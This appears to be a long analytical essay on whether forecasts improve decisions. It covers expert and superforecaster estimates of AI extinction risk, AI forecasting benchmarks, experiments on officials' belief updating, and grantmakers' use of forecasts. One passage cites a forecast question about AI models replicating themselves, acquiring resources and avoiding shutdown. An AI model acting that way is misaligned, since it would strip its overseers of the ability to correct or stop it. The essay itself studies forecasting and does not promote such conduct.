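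Those who trust the superforecasters can point to their record in earlier tournaments and to reasons for doubting the specialists. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Specialists who agreed to spend months debating human extinction may also have been unusually open to the possibility. And extinction depends on war, politics and logistics as well as on AI, so knowledge of AI is only part of what a forecaster needs.

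In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of AI specialists gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the specialists, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher on this measure because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have talked about forecasts a lot. They were no better than the specialists at predicting the specialists' answers.

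The superforecasters' low estimates may be less reliable than their record suggests, because they earned that record mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years. In the XPT, FRI found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on long-range risk, so the scores so far don't support either side over the other. Other forecasters with good records have been more worried. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The figures are not directly comparable, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but this difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

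A more basic problem is that estimates this small may depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An FRI employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. Forecasters also have little incentive to report small probabilities accurately, a problem that Scott Alexander raised in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Under a Brier score, someone who believes a risk is 0.4% and reports 3% can expect to lose less than 0.001 points.

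The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is a reason to doubt their risk estimates, but a limited one. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 0.225% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. For the specialists who answered, the medians were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore raises the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold but leaves it at a sixth of the specialists'. Most of the remaining gap is about how dangerous such systems would be, and we can learn little about that from results on MATH or MMLU.

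In FRI's 22-person project, the worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, although both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then. Karger said that the best short-term question they could find would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The groups were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

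Whether this matters depends on the decision. When FRI asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. A funder deciding on its next grant would have got the same answer from either group. The groups disagreed about how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far on these risks. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in that case.

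Some critics think the low estimates do harm. One argued that a 1% chance of extinction from AI was "ludicrous" and that FRI's advice to AI companies may have made their safety policies worse. FRI's chief executive replied that its work for the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. The XPT figures are best read as a careful record of what each group believed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. A policy that makes sense only if the extinction risk is below 1% needs stronger evidence than these figures.

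### LEAP and its first results

LEAP surveys more AI specialists, more often, and about nearer events. Open Philanthropy granted the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $1,071,000 over two years for such a panel (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a survey each month. FRI plans to continue the surveys for three years and also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

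People who build AI are a minority of the LEAP panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That mix suits questions about jobs and adoption, but many panelists may know little more than a superforecaster does about how fast AI models will improve.

The clearest miss so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% on its hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Either the panelists did not know the current scores or the model appeared after they had answered. In both cases, looking up the latest result gave a better number than relying on the panel.

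FRI's chief executive has said he is underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks, with some exceptions, including forecasts of uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people at a task. He would like to use the panel to identify which individuals deserve trust, and FRI is working on a list of top AI forecasters. That list might be more useful to a decision-maker than the panel's median forecast, but only if the same people remain more accurate on later questions.

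In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented the forecasts in June. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes four times out of five. The trend has steepened, so a forecast depends heavily on which part of it the forecaster extends. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which implies growth of 3.3 times in a year. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which implies 7.2 times. If that faster rate continued, a forecast based on the older one would be too low by about half after a year.

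Those forecasts have barely been tested. METR seems to have published no new horizons between June and early September 2026, and it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast can therefore become impossible to score because AI has improved beyond what the tasks can measure, and this is most likely when the forecasts were furthest off.

Panelists in the same survey forecast AGI, defined as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

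Letting the panel decide the answer makes it possible to score vague questions, but it can mislead readers, as happened at LEAP's launch in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had actually forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A panelist who is certain that 23 of every 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. After readers pointed this out, FRI corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

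Other surveys do not show a simple bias against AI. The AI Digest survey asks hundreds of people each year for forecasts twelve months ahead. Its organisers scored the first round with the research group Epoch AI, which published the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI revenue exceeded the forecasts, contrary to the common belief that people underestimate AI's test scores but overestimate its real-world effects. Respondents who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, but this may mainly reflect how little a few one-year questions can distinguish the two views. Eli Lifland, who helped to run the survey, warns against reading much into individual rankings for the same reason.

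### AI systems as forecasters

FRI runs a benchmark, ForecastBench, that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The systems answer before the outcomes are known, so they cannot have learned the answers in training.

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says that the best AI systems have probably drawn level with superforecasters. Three entries from the company Torchcast lead the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which lists a system once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The main leaderboard adds systems 50 days after submission. Torchcast told FRI that its entries combine its own models with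 commercial ones, which gather evidence and compare different views before producing a probability. FRI says its checks suggest that the early rankings are robust, and it expects many systems to finish above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, disputes this. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one was still above it in April. It puts the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059, an error about 50% larger. LEAP had also asked superforecasters when AI would beat them, and in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment accused FRI of making them sound more "bullish" about AI forecasting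 than they were.

The two claims are compatible, because FRI's rests mainly on dataset questions and Good Judgment's on market questions. Dataset questions are about statistics, which often continue along their trend, and simple methods also matched people on such questions in the XPT. Market questions more often require judgment about what particular people will do, and humans seem to have kept a lead on these, at least until the spring.

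Metaculus has found a larger gap between bots and a team of its professional forecasters in its own contests. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on Metaculus's scale in the four quarters from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025. Only the 8.9-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). In the spring of 2026, ten professionals still beat the best bots on a shared set of 99 questions. The review also gives a reason to doubt several papers that claim parity. They tested models on questions that had already resolved, and information about the answers can leak into such tests.

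If AI systems match the best human forecasters, forecasts will become much cheaper. Officials could ask an AI system a question on the morning of a meeting, which would help with the problem of timing. FRI's chief executive expects that they could also give it confidential documents, which public tournaments cannot use. Forecasts about rejected policies would be no easier to check.

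## Experiments on how decision-makers use forecasts

Researchers can measure how information affects decisions by giving it to some people at random and comparing their decisions with those of people who didn't receive it. Such an experiment can separately detect whether the information changed people's beliefs, changed their choices, or improved their choices. As the manager's case showed, a changed belief doesn't guarantee a changed choice, and a changed choice isn't necessarily a better one.

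The experiments closest to this question mostly gave officials information other than forecasts, such as the results of past trials or probabilities in invented scenarios. Each leaves out at least one step between a forecast and a better decision.

### Changed beliefs

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would help if their town adopted it. They then told the officials the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and asked again. On average, the officials moved about 30% of the way from their first estimate to the trial's result, so someone who expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a gain of 20 would have moved to about 13. Psychologists measure how far people take advice in the same way. About a quarter of the officials did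 not change their estimate at all.

The researchers did not ask how sure the officials were to begin with, so we can't tell whether 30% was too little. But the officials did give too little weight to trial size. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so on standard assumptions it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's own estimate, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

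Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran a similar experiment with 400 government officials, development bank staff and researchers, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results from two studies, and then revised their probabilities. They moved further towards results that were better than they had expected than towards results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, though the evidence for this was weaker. Before seeing the results, government officials were the most certain of their beliefs, and they knew less about the programmes than the researchers did.

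These errors accumulate as people see more studies. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, a participant would expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and would be too confident in that estimate. If officials treat forecasts the same way, encouraging forecasts will convince them too easily, and a forecast from three people will impress them almost as much as one from thirty. But neither experiment tested forecasts, and both measured beliefs within minutes of participants seeing the evidence.

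Decision-makers also respond to who gives the advice. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked officials and aid workers to choose between hypothetical programmes. The World Bank puts the sample at 156 people from five workshops. Government officials would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the entire effect of most programmes. American education officials in a study by Nakajima (2021) likewise preferred research from places like their own. A minister may therefore favour an adviser they know over a foreign forecasting platform, even one with good Brier scores.

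### Changed choices

Hjort and colleagues also followed real decisions. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers and the trials that had found them effective. Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points.

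Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and the effect averaged over everyone invited was roughly 4 points. That average is more relevant to an organisation estimating what it would gain from sending forecasts that many recipients will not open. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that mayors had only learned that the letters existed, or that a recommendation alone would have worked as well.

The setting also made adoption easier. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without asking many people, and an organisation the mayors trusted hosted the session. A programme officer with her own grant budget is in a fairly similar position. A minister deciding whether to license AI models would face higher costs and organised opposition, and would have a forecast rather than a completed trial.

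Vivalt and Coville tested a choice closer to a funder's. They asked 308 of their participants to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one allocation, drawn at random. The share going to cash transfers rose by 7.1 points when their reported effect was one percentage point higher, and fell by 8.4 points when participants saw a wide confidence interval. The evidence therefore changed choices, at least when the sum was small and participants had no colleagues or applicants to answer to.

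Only one of these experiments used the kind of probabilities that forecasters supply. Intelligence agencies often prefer words such as "likely", partly because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. They gave 208 of them three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Half, chosen at random, read the probabilities in words, and the rest read them as percentages. The officials then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for acting now and for waiting to learn more.

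Numbers did not make these officials bolder. Their average support for action was 0.1 points lower with numbers than with words, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). In one version of the hostage rescue, which put the chance that the hostages were at the site at 65%, or "likely", support was 0.92 points lower with numbers (p = 0.03). One such result among nine versions could easily be luck, but when the researchers gave the same version to a separate group of 199 officials, support for action was again lower with numbers than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). Perhaps some officials take "likely" to mean more than 65%.

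This is good evidence that numerical probabilities don't make officials reckless. It doesn't show what a forecast adds, because every official received a probability in some form. It also doesn't show that the choices improved, since hostages can die while officials wait.

Friedman and colleagues found that when the officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident than choosing from a list of words did. The effect was stronger among those who were poor at the task. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

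### Better choices

*Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Otis, tested how often expert forecasts identify the better of two policies. It used seven randomised trials of competing policies, which showed which policies had larger effects. Otis collected more than 9,000 forecasts of the trials' results from 863 experts, mostly economists and doctoral students, and compared the policies in 161 pairs. A single expert's forecasts picked the policy with the larger effect 65% of the time. The average forecast of ten experts did so 82% of the time, and the average of thirty did so 86% of the time.

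One of the trials, in Sweden, compared two ways to encourage Covid vaccination. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, and information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7. Single experts picked the payment 55% of the time, and groups of ten did so 95% of the time. A health ministry that relied on ten experts instead of one could therefore have expected vaccination to be about 1.3 points higher (40% of the 3.3-point difference).

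But no ministry saw these forecasts. Otis calculated what a decision-maker who always followed the experts would have chosen, and Hjort's results for mayors suggest that many would not follow them. He also compared crowds with single experts, but a ministry would otherwise rely on its own staff, who may forecast better or worse. The ranking also ignores cost, and paying each person $24 is expensive if most recipients would have had the vaccine anyway. The 161 pairs overlap and come from only seven trials, so the percentages are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

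Decision-makers may not want the average of a crowd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes how people "chase expertise" when choosing whose forecasts to rely on. When researchers pointed out that they could choose a small group, people still looked for the best experts but hedged by choosing at least two. Picking accurate forecasters is hard. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports that more confident forecasters were less accurate and that expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy.

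### Forecasts for planning experiments

DellaVigna and Vivalt's data come from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and ask others to forecast the results before they are known. By June 2026 it listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. The paper covers the 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

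The decision-makers here are researchers choosing how many people to include in a trial. Suppose they want to raise vaccination from 50% and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If they forecast a gain of 4 percentage points, they need about 2,400 people in each group. If the real gain is only 3 points, they would need about 4,300, and a trial with 2,400 per group has only about a 55% chance of detecting it. A researcher who knows that forecasts tend to be too high can correct for this.

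One of the paper's two authors described this use in 2026, in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay against further grants for forecasting. The commenter would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to plan its size. Averaging forecasts had cut the squared error by about 60%, and other adjustments had cut the remaining error by about another 60%. The commenter thought economists were only beginning to hear of the practice, but said that if they were not using forecasts more a year later, that would be evidence for the essay's case. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, told the Social Science Prediction Platform that deciding with policymakers which outcomes to forecast can also reveal a mismatch between their goals and the policy's likely effects, and lead them to refine the policy.

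In the same comments, the author mentioned planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in the field, which would address the question directly. The author gave no details of who would take part or what the trial would measure.

### How an organisation could test itself

An organisation that pays for forecasts could run its own experiments instead of waiting for academics. For example, a foundation might make 200 similar choices a year between two versions of a project that cost the same.

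1. Before anyone sees a forecast, the officer in charge records which version she intends to fund and her threshold, meaning how many points ahead the other version would have to be for her to switch.
2. Forecasters give the chance that the project will meet its target under each version, for all 200 choices.
3. A computer picks 100 of the choices at random. Officers see the forecasts for these, and the foundation seals the rest.
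4. Officers make their final decisions, and the foundation counts how many differ from the recorded intention in each half.
5. A year later, it counts how many projects in each half met their target.

Suppose officers depart from their recorded intention in 25 of the 100 choices with forecasts and in 10 of the 100 without. Because people also change their minds for other reasons, the forecasts account for about 15 of the 25 changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. A foundation that had recorded its intentions but sealed none of the forecasts would have attributed all 25 changes to them.

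Finding out whether the decisions improved is much harder. If each of the 15 extra switches raised a project's chance of success from 40% to 60%, the success rate over all 100 choices would rise by only 3 percentage points. The table gives the total number of decisions, across both halves, that the foundation would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

| Effect to detect | Without forecasts | With forecasts | Decisions needed |
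|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise in changed decisions | 10% | 25% | 200 |
| Small rise in changed decisions | 10% | 15% | 1,400 |
| More successes, all decisions | 40% | 43% | 8,500 |
| More successes, only where the forecast crosses the threshold | 40% | 50% | 2,600 |

The last row shows why the officer should record her threshold and the foundation should commission and seal forecasts even for the choices she makes without seeing them. The foundation can later open the sealed forecasts, find the choices in which she would have had reason to switch, and compare only those with their counterparts in the other half. The row assumes that forecasts cross the threshold in 30% of choices and that this makes officers switch half the time.

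Such tests are rare, probably mainly because few foundations make 2,600 comparable choices in a decade, and a ministry may face a particular choice only once. Officials may also dislike recording an intention that later looks foolish, or withholding information that their employer has paid for. The objection to withholding information is weaker when forecasters can cover only half of the choices anyway, since a lottery is then a fair way to allocate their time. *Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence* describes a randomised experiment that Hoyos and colleagues fitted into Colombia's national planning cycle. They varied the information that municipal officials received about programmes to prevent violence against women, but measured beliefs and stated intentions, which are easier to collect than results.

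This design could make the effect of forecasts look smaller than it is, because an officer who sees them for half of her choices may start to think differently about the others. Writing down a threshold may also improve her decisions even without a forecast. To test the value of the process as well, the foundation would need a third group of choices in which officers hold a structured discussion instead.

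An organisation can test how a forecast affects a single large decision by giving the same file to two groups of experienced officers, adding the forecast to one group's copy, and comparing their recommendations. Twenty people in each group could be enough to detect a large difference, although people who know that their answer will not count may follow a forecast more readily than a minister would. It is simpler to compare the final decision with a draft written before the forecast arrived, but other news from the same week may have caused any change.

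## Cases where forecasts reached grantmakers

Foundations are a good place to look for decisions that forecasts have changed, because grant officers answer to fewer people than ministers do, and several foundations both pay for forecasts and publish their reasons for making grants. Even so, the public evidence for the cases below shows at most that a forecast was "named as a reason". GiveWell, which appears twice in the table, is an American organisation that looks for cost-effective charities, mostly in global health, and directs money to them.

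| Forecasts | What the funder did | Highest level shown |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, on AI risk and AI test scores | Open Philanthropy invited proposals for harder AI tests | Named as a reason |
| Good Judgment, on cuts to American aid | GiveWell searched harder for gaps to fill | Named as a reason |
| Metaculus users, on GiveWell's grants | GiveWell read and rated their comments | Consulted |
| Open Philanthropy staff, on their own grants | Staff recorded and scored the predictions | Consulted |
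| Researchers, on cultivated meat | Donors may have moved money to other work | None, though one observer claims a changed decision |

### The XPT and the call for harder AI tests

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the XPT "partially inspired" Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. The forecasts had implied that AI systems would soon score too high on most existing benchmarks for the tests to tell them apart. They had also shown that progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg said FRI had heard that this played a role in the call for proposals, but he did not say from whom.

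He almost certainly means the call that Ajeya Cotra, then a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, announced on 10 November 2023. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) invited bids for benchmarks and, separately, for other research on the real-world effects of large language models. The benchmarks had to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Coefficient Giving closed the benchmarks call in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

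Open Philanthropy argued in the call that existing benchmarks could not settle the debate about what AI would soon be able to do, and that people who argued about it rarely came to agree. A footnote gives the XPT as an example. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the most worried third of participants and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet both groups expected the best AI system to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030. A score of 87% on MATH would therefore give neither group a reason to change its mind about the danger.

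Another footnote draws on FRI's later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. They forecast whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave this a 28.3% chance and the sceptics 1%, and the sceptics expected to become more worried if it happened. Open Philanthropy took this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds. It asked for benchmarks on which a high score would make a sceptic more open to the danger and a low score would reassure a worried person.

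The XPT is therefore among the reasons for the call. It seems to have been useful because two groups with very different fears made nearly identical forecasts of test scores, rather than because those forecasts were accurate. Both groups expected slower progress on the MATH benchmark than occurred, which strengthened the case for harder tests.

Saturation, the other part of Rosenberg's account, has less support in the text. Open Philanthropy did not cite the XPT as evidence that benchmarks would saturate, and a score of 87% seven years later is hardly imminent saturation. It did complain of saturation when it invited further proposals in 2025, but it based that complaint on actual scores. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that AI systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at its release, and a later OpenAI model scored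 25%.

Open Philanthropy would probably have issued some call for better benchmarks without the XPT. The dates are consistent with influence from the tournament, since FRI published the results in July 2023, and in late July and early August Cotra wrote her first description of the projects she hoped to fund. They are equally consistent with a reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and which the call mentions in its opening sentence. When Cotra described her plan to outside experts before the launch, she compared it to recent work by ARC Evals. She expected better tests to persuade people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and to let governments and companies tie precautions to what AI systems could do. The slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give similar reasons and do not mention the XPT. The XPT may have influenced which benchmarks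 Open Philanthropy asked for, but showing that would take a draft written before Cotra read the results.

Cotra also consulted experts more directly. Better tests might speed up AI development, so she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether the calls would do more harm than good, mainly to check whether a majority would want to stop them. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. These were opinions rather than forecasts that could be scored, but they arrived before the launch, and she had said what result would count against it. A critic objected that she had chosen the respondents herself, that the survey was not anonymous, and that she had a lot of influence over funding in their field. Those are good reasons to think a negative majority was always unlikely.

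Another critic asked FRI to estimate how much its influence on such decisions was worth. If the XPT raised the chance that the call went ahead from 80% to 90%, and the $25 million did 20% more good than it would have done elsewhere, the XPT would deserve credit for a tenth of a $5 million gain, or $500,000. If the call would have gone ahead anyway, the XPT deserves credit only for any improvement in the call's design. Government institutes in Britain and the United States used two of the benchmarks funded by the grants, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology research, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

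Some of the money went back into forecasting. Through its benchmarks call, Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments that compared language models with human forecasters. Grants from the companion call totaled $2 million and, according to Coefficient Giving, included funding for a panel of experts, probably LEAP, to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. A forecast that leads a funder to buy more forecasts has influenced a grant, but the benefit still depends on somebody using the new forecasts.

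### GiveWell and the cuts to American aid

In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and cancelled thousands of programmes. GiveWell had to decide which funding gaps to investigate and whether to raise its bar, the amount of good per dollar it requires of a grant. A higher bar would make sense if many excellent programmes were about to lose their funding. A forecast of US aid spending was directly relevant to both decisions.

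GiveWell (2025) says that it and Open Philanthropy each paid Good Judgment $72,000 for six forecasts. Two were about total American spending on global health and on foreign assistance, and forecasters would update these for a year. The other four were one-time estimates for HIV, malaria, the Global Fund (which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) and Gavi (which supplies vaccines). Good Judgment contracted 25 superforecasters.

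GiveWell also asked 11 outside experts, its own researchers and Metaculus users for forecasts, and made some estimates with the help of a language model. GiveWell (2025) published the results side by side. In the table, the aid columns show expected American spending in fiscal year 2026 as a percentage of 2024 spending. The last two columns show the money each body was expected to raise as a percentage of what it had asked for or said it needed.

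| Forecasters | All health aid | Malaria aid | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 52% | 61% | 59% | 71% |
| Superforecasters | 52% | 45% | 83% | 92% |
| GiveWell staff | 36% | 38% | 66% | 71% |
| Metaculus users | 71% | 78% | 79% | 96% |
| Language model | 68% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

Only four to nine Metaculus users answered each of these questions, so their row deserves little weight. Alex Cohen of GiveWell said in its *Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding* (2025) that staff had sought several perspectives because so much was uncertain. The superforecasters' rough 80% interval for all health aid ran from 18% to 73%, and GiveWell noted that even this range was too narrow.

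The superforecasters' 52% is the product of two estimates. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025) gives a median forecast that funding would be 65% of the 2024 level and that the government would spend 80% of it. Good Judgment can score the 65% against figures from KFF, a health research organisation, once they cover the whole fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026. It collected the 80% estimate in an informal survey outside its forecasting platform. GiveWell cared most about how much money would be spent, but the funding figure was easier to check.

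GiveWell put no substantial weight on any single number and concluded that large cuts were plausible. GiveWell's Teryn Mattox said in a podcast that the superforecasters' estimate was consistent with those of experts and staff. That is broadly true, although staff expected deeper cuts. Such agreement can make funders more confident, but it seldom gives them a reason to choose differently.

The forecasts for the Global Fund differed more. The fund had asked for $18 billion. The experts' figure implied it would raise about $10.6 billion, and the superforecasters' implied $15 billion. A funder deciding how much malaria work to fund itself might well choose differently depending on which group it believed. GiveWell published both estimates without choosing between them.

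GiveWell's *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts* mentions its researchers' forecast of a 50% cut in American health funding and says that "in response" GiveWell is doing more to find and fund good opportunities. This presents the forecast as a reason, but the same passage describes frozen payments and staff layoffs that had already happened, and GiveWell would surely have responded to those without a forecast.

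Unusually, GiveWell also recorded a 20% chance that Good Judgment's forecasts would lead it to make at least one different grant decision by March 2026. Its page still showed no result in December 2025, three months before the deadline. At 20%, a changed decision would have to be worth $360,000 to repay the $72,000 GiveWell spent, leaving aside what it learned and any use others made of the forecasts. For a $5 million grant, that means doing about 7% more good. This gain is plausible, so buying the forecasts could make sense even though GiveWell thought they probably wouldn't change any grant decision.

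### What GiveWell learned from outside forecasters

GiveWell had already asked the public to forecast the results of its own grants. GiveWell (2024) announced a Metaculus page for the forecasts, with $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. Donors later raised the total to $3,500. Three GiveWell researchers scored each comment for clarity, reasoning and impact without seeing who had written it.

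The questions were precise, such as whether water treatment devices would serve at least 5.8 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh by the end of a programme's fourth year. But the lessons GiveWell described came from the comments rather than the probabilities. The winning comment listed possible biases in a study of whether eyeglasses raise household spending in Kenya and India. Another pointed out that GiveWell had not fully explained an adjustment in its estimates of chlorine in household water, and raised the effects of boiling and the seasons, which GiveWell had barely considered.

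GiveWell said the most useful comments brought new evidence or criticised its models, but it did not report changing a grant because of them. The questions concerned programmes and studies it was already supporting, so a good comment could mostly affect a renewal or a similar future grant. The series gives some support to the view that forecasting is useful for the reasoning it produces, though GiveWell might have received the same criticism by offering prizes for critiques alone. It rated the second-best comment highly even though most of the comment's claims were unrelated to the prediction.

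A more direct test came in April 2025, when GiveWell paid FRI to collect expert forecasts of how much water chlorination reduces deaths. GiveWell's *Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect of Water Chlorination* (2025) explains that this estimate had received less scrutiny than those for its other main programmes. The estimate directly affects funding decisions. If most of a programme's estimated benefit comes from averted deaths, an expert forecast half as large as GiveWell's estimate would nearly halve the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness, and a programme just above GiveWell's funding bar would fall below it. GiveWell also hoped that the experts' written reasons would show where they disagreed, and called the project a pilot that it could repeat in other areas.

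### Predictions about a funder's own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded numerical predictions about their grants since early 2016. According to the organization's *Internal Forecasts*, they do this to state the predictions implicit in a decision and check their accuracy later. A typical prediction might be the chance that a grantee will hold a planned workshop by a certain date.

The predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217. Statisticians can split such a score into three parts:

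0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.250 is the score of someone who always answers 50% when half of the predicted events happen. The 0.004 is the penalty for miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities staff gave and how often such events happened. That gap was typically about 6 percentage points, which is small. The 0.037 is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Staff would have earned the same credit by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, one of which came true 69% of the time and the other 31%.

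So the officers' judgments were informative. But perfect calibration would have improved their Brier score only to 0.213, so teaching them as a group to correct their probabilities would have helped little, although some individuals may have been much worse than the average. A larger improvement would require knowing more about the projects, and an officer can't learn from a Brier score what she missed.

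The scores are limited evidence of how well officers choose grants. The same person usually writes a prediction and later decides whether it came true, which leaves room for generous readings. Officers also choose their own questions, so nobody can fairly compare their Brier score of 0.217 with the scores of forecasters in a tournament. The foundation can learn whether a project met its targets only if somebody funded it, so an officer who turns down excellent projects could still have a very good score.

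Open Philanthropy hoped that more accurate predictions would in theory improve its decisions on average, and that using numbers would make discussions between officers and their managers clearer. It also planned to compare grantees' performance with what it had expected of them. An organisation that missed a target its officer had given a 90% chance of being met might then face harder questions at renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reviews the practice. It reports calibration and Brier scores, and finds that longer-term predictions were no less accurate than shorter-term ones. These results don't show what officers did after seeing their scores, or whether scoring changed later grants.

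The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities from pooled donations, forecasts the outcomes of its grants, according to a reader's reply to an essay by James Newport of the Swift Centre. The reader offered this as an example of how animal charities could use forecasting, but gave no case in which a forecast had changed a grant.

### A forecasting practice at a think tank

Founders Pledge recently made a large grant for a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Unlike in the other cases, the funder acted on a view about forecasting rather than on a forecast. The grantmaker who investigated the grant thinks there is a better case for paying to establish forecasting inside influential institutions than for funding better techniques or new platforms.

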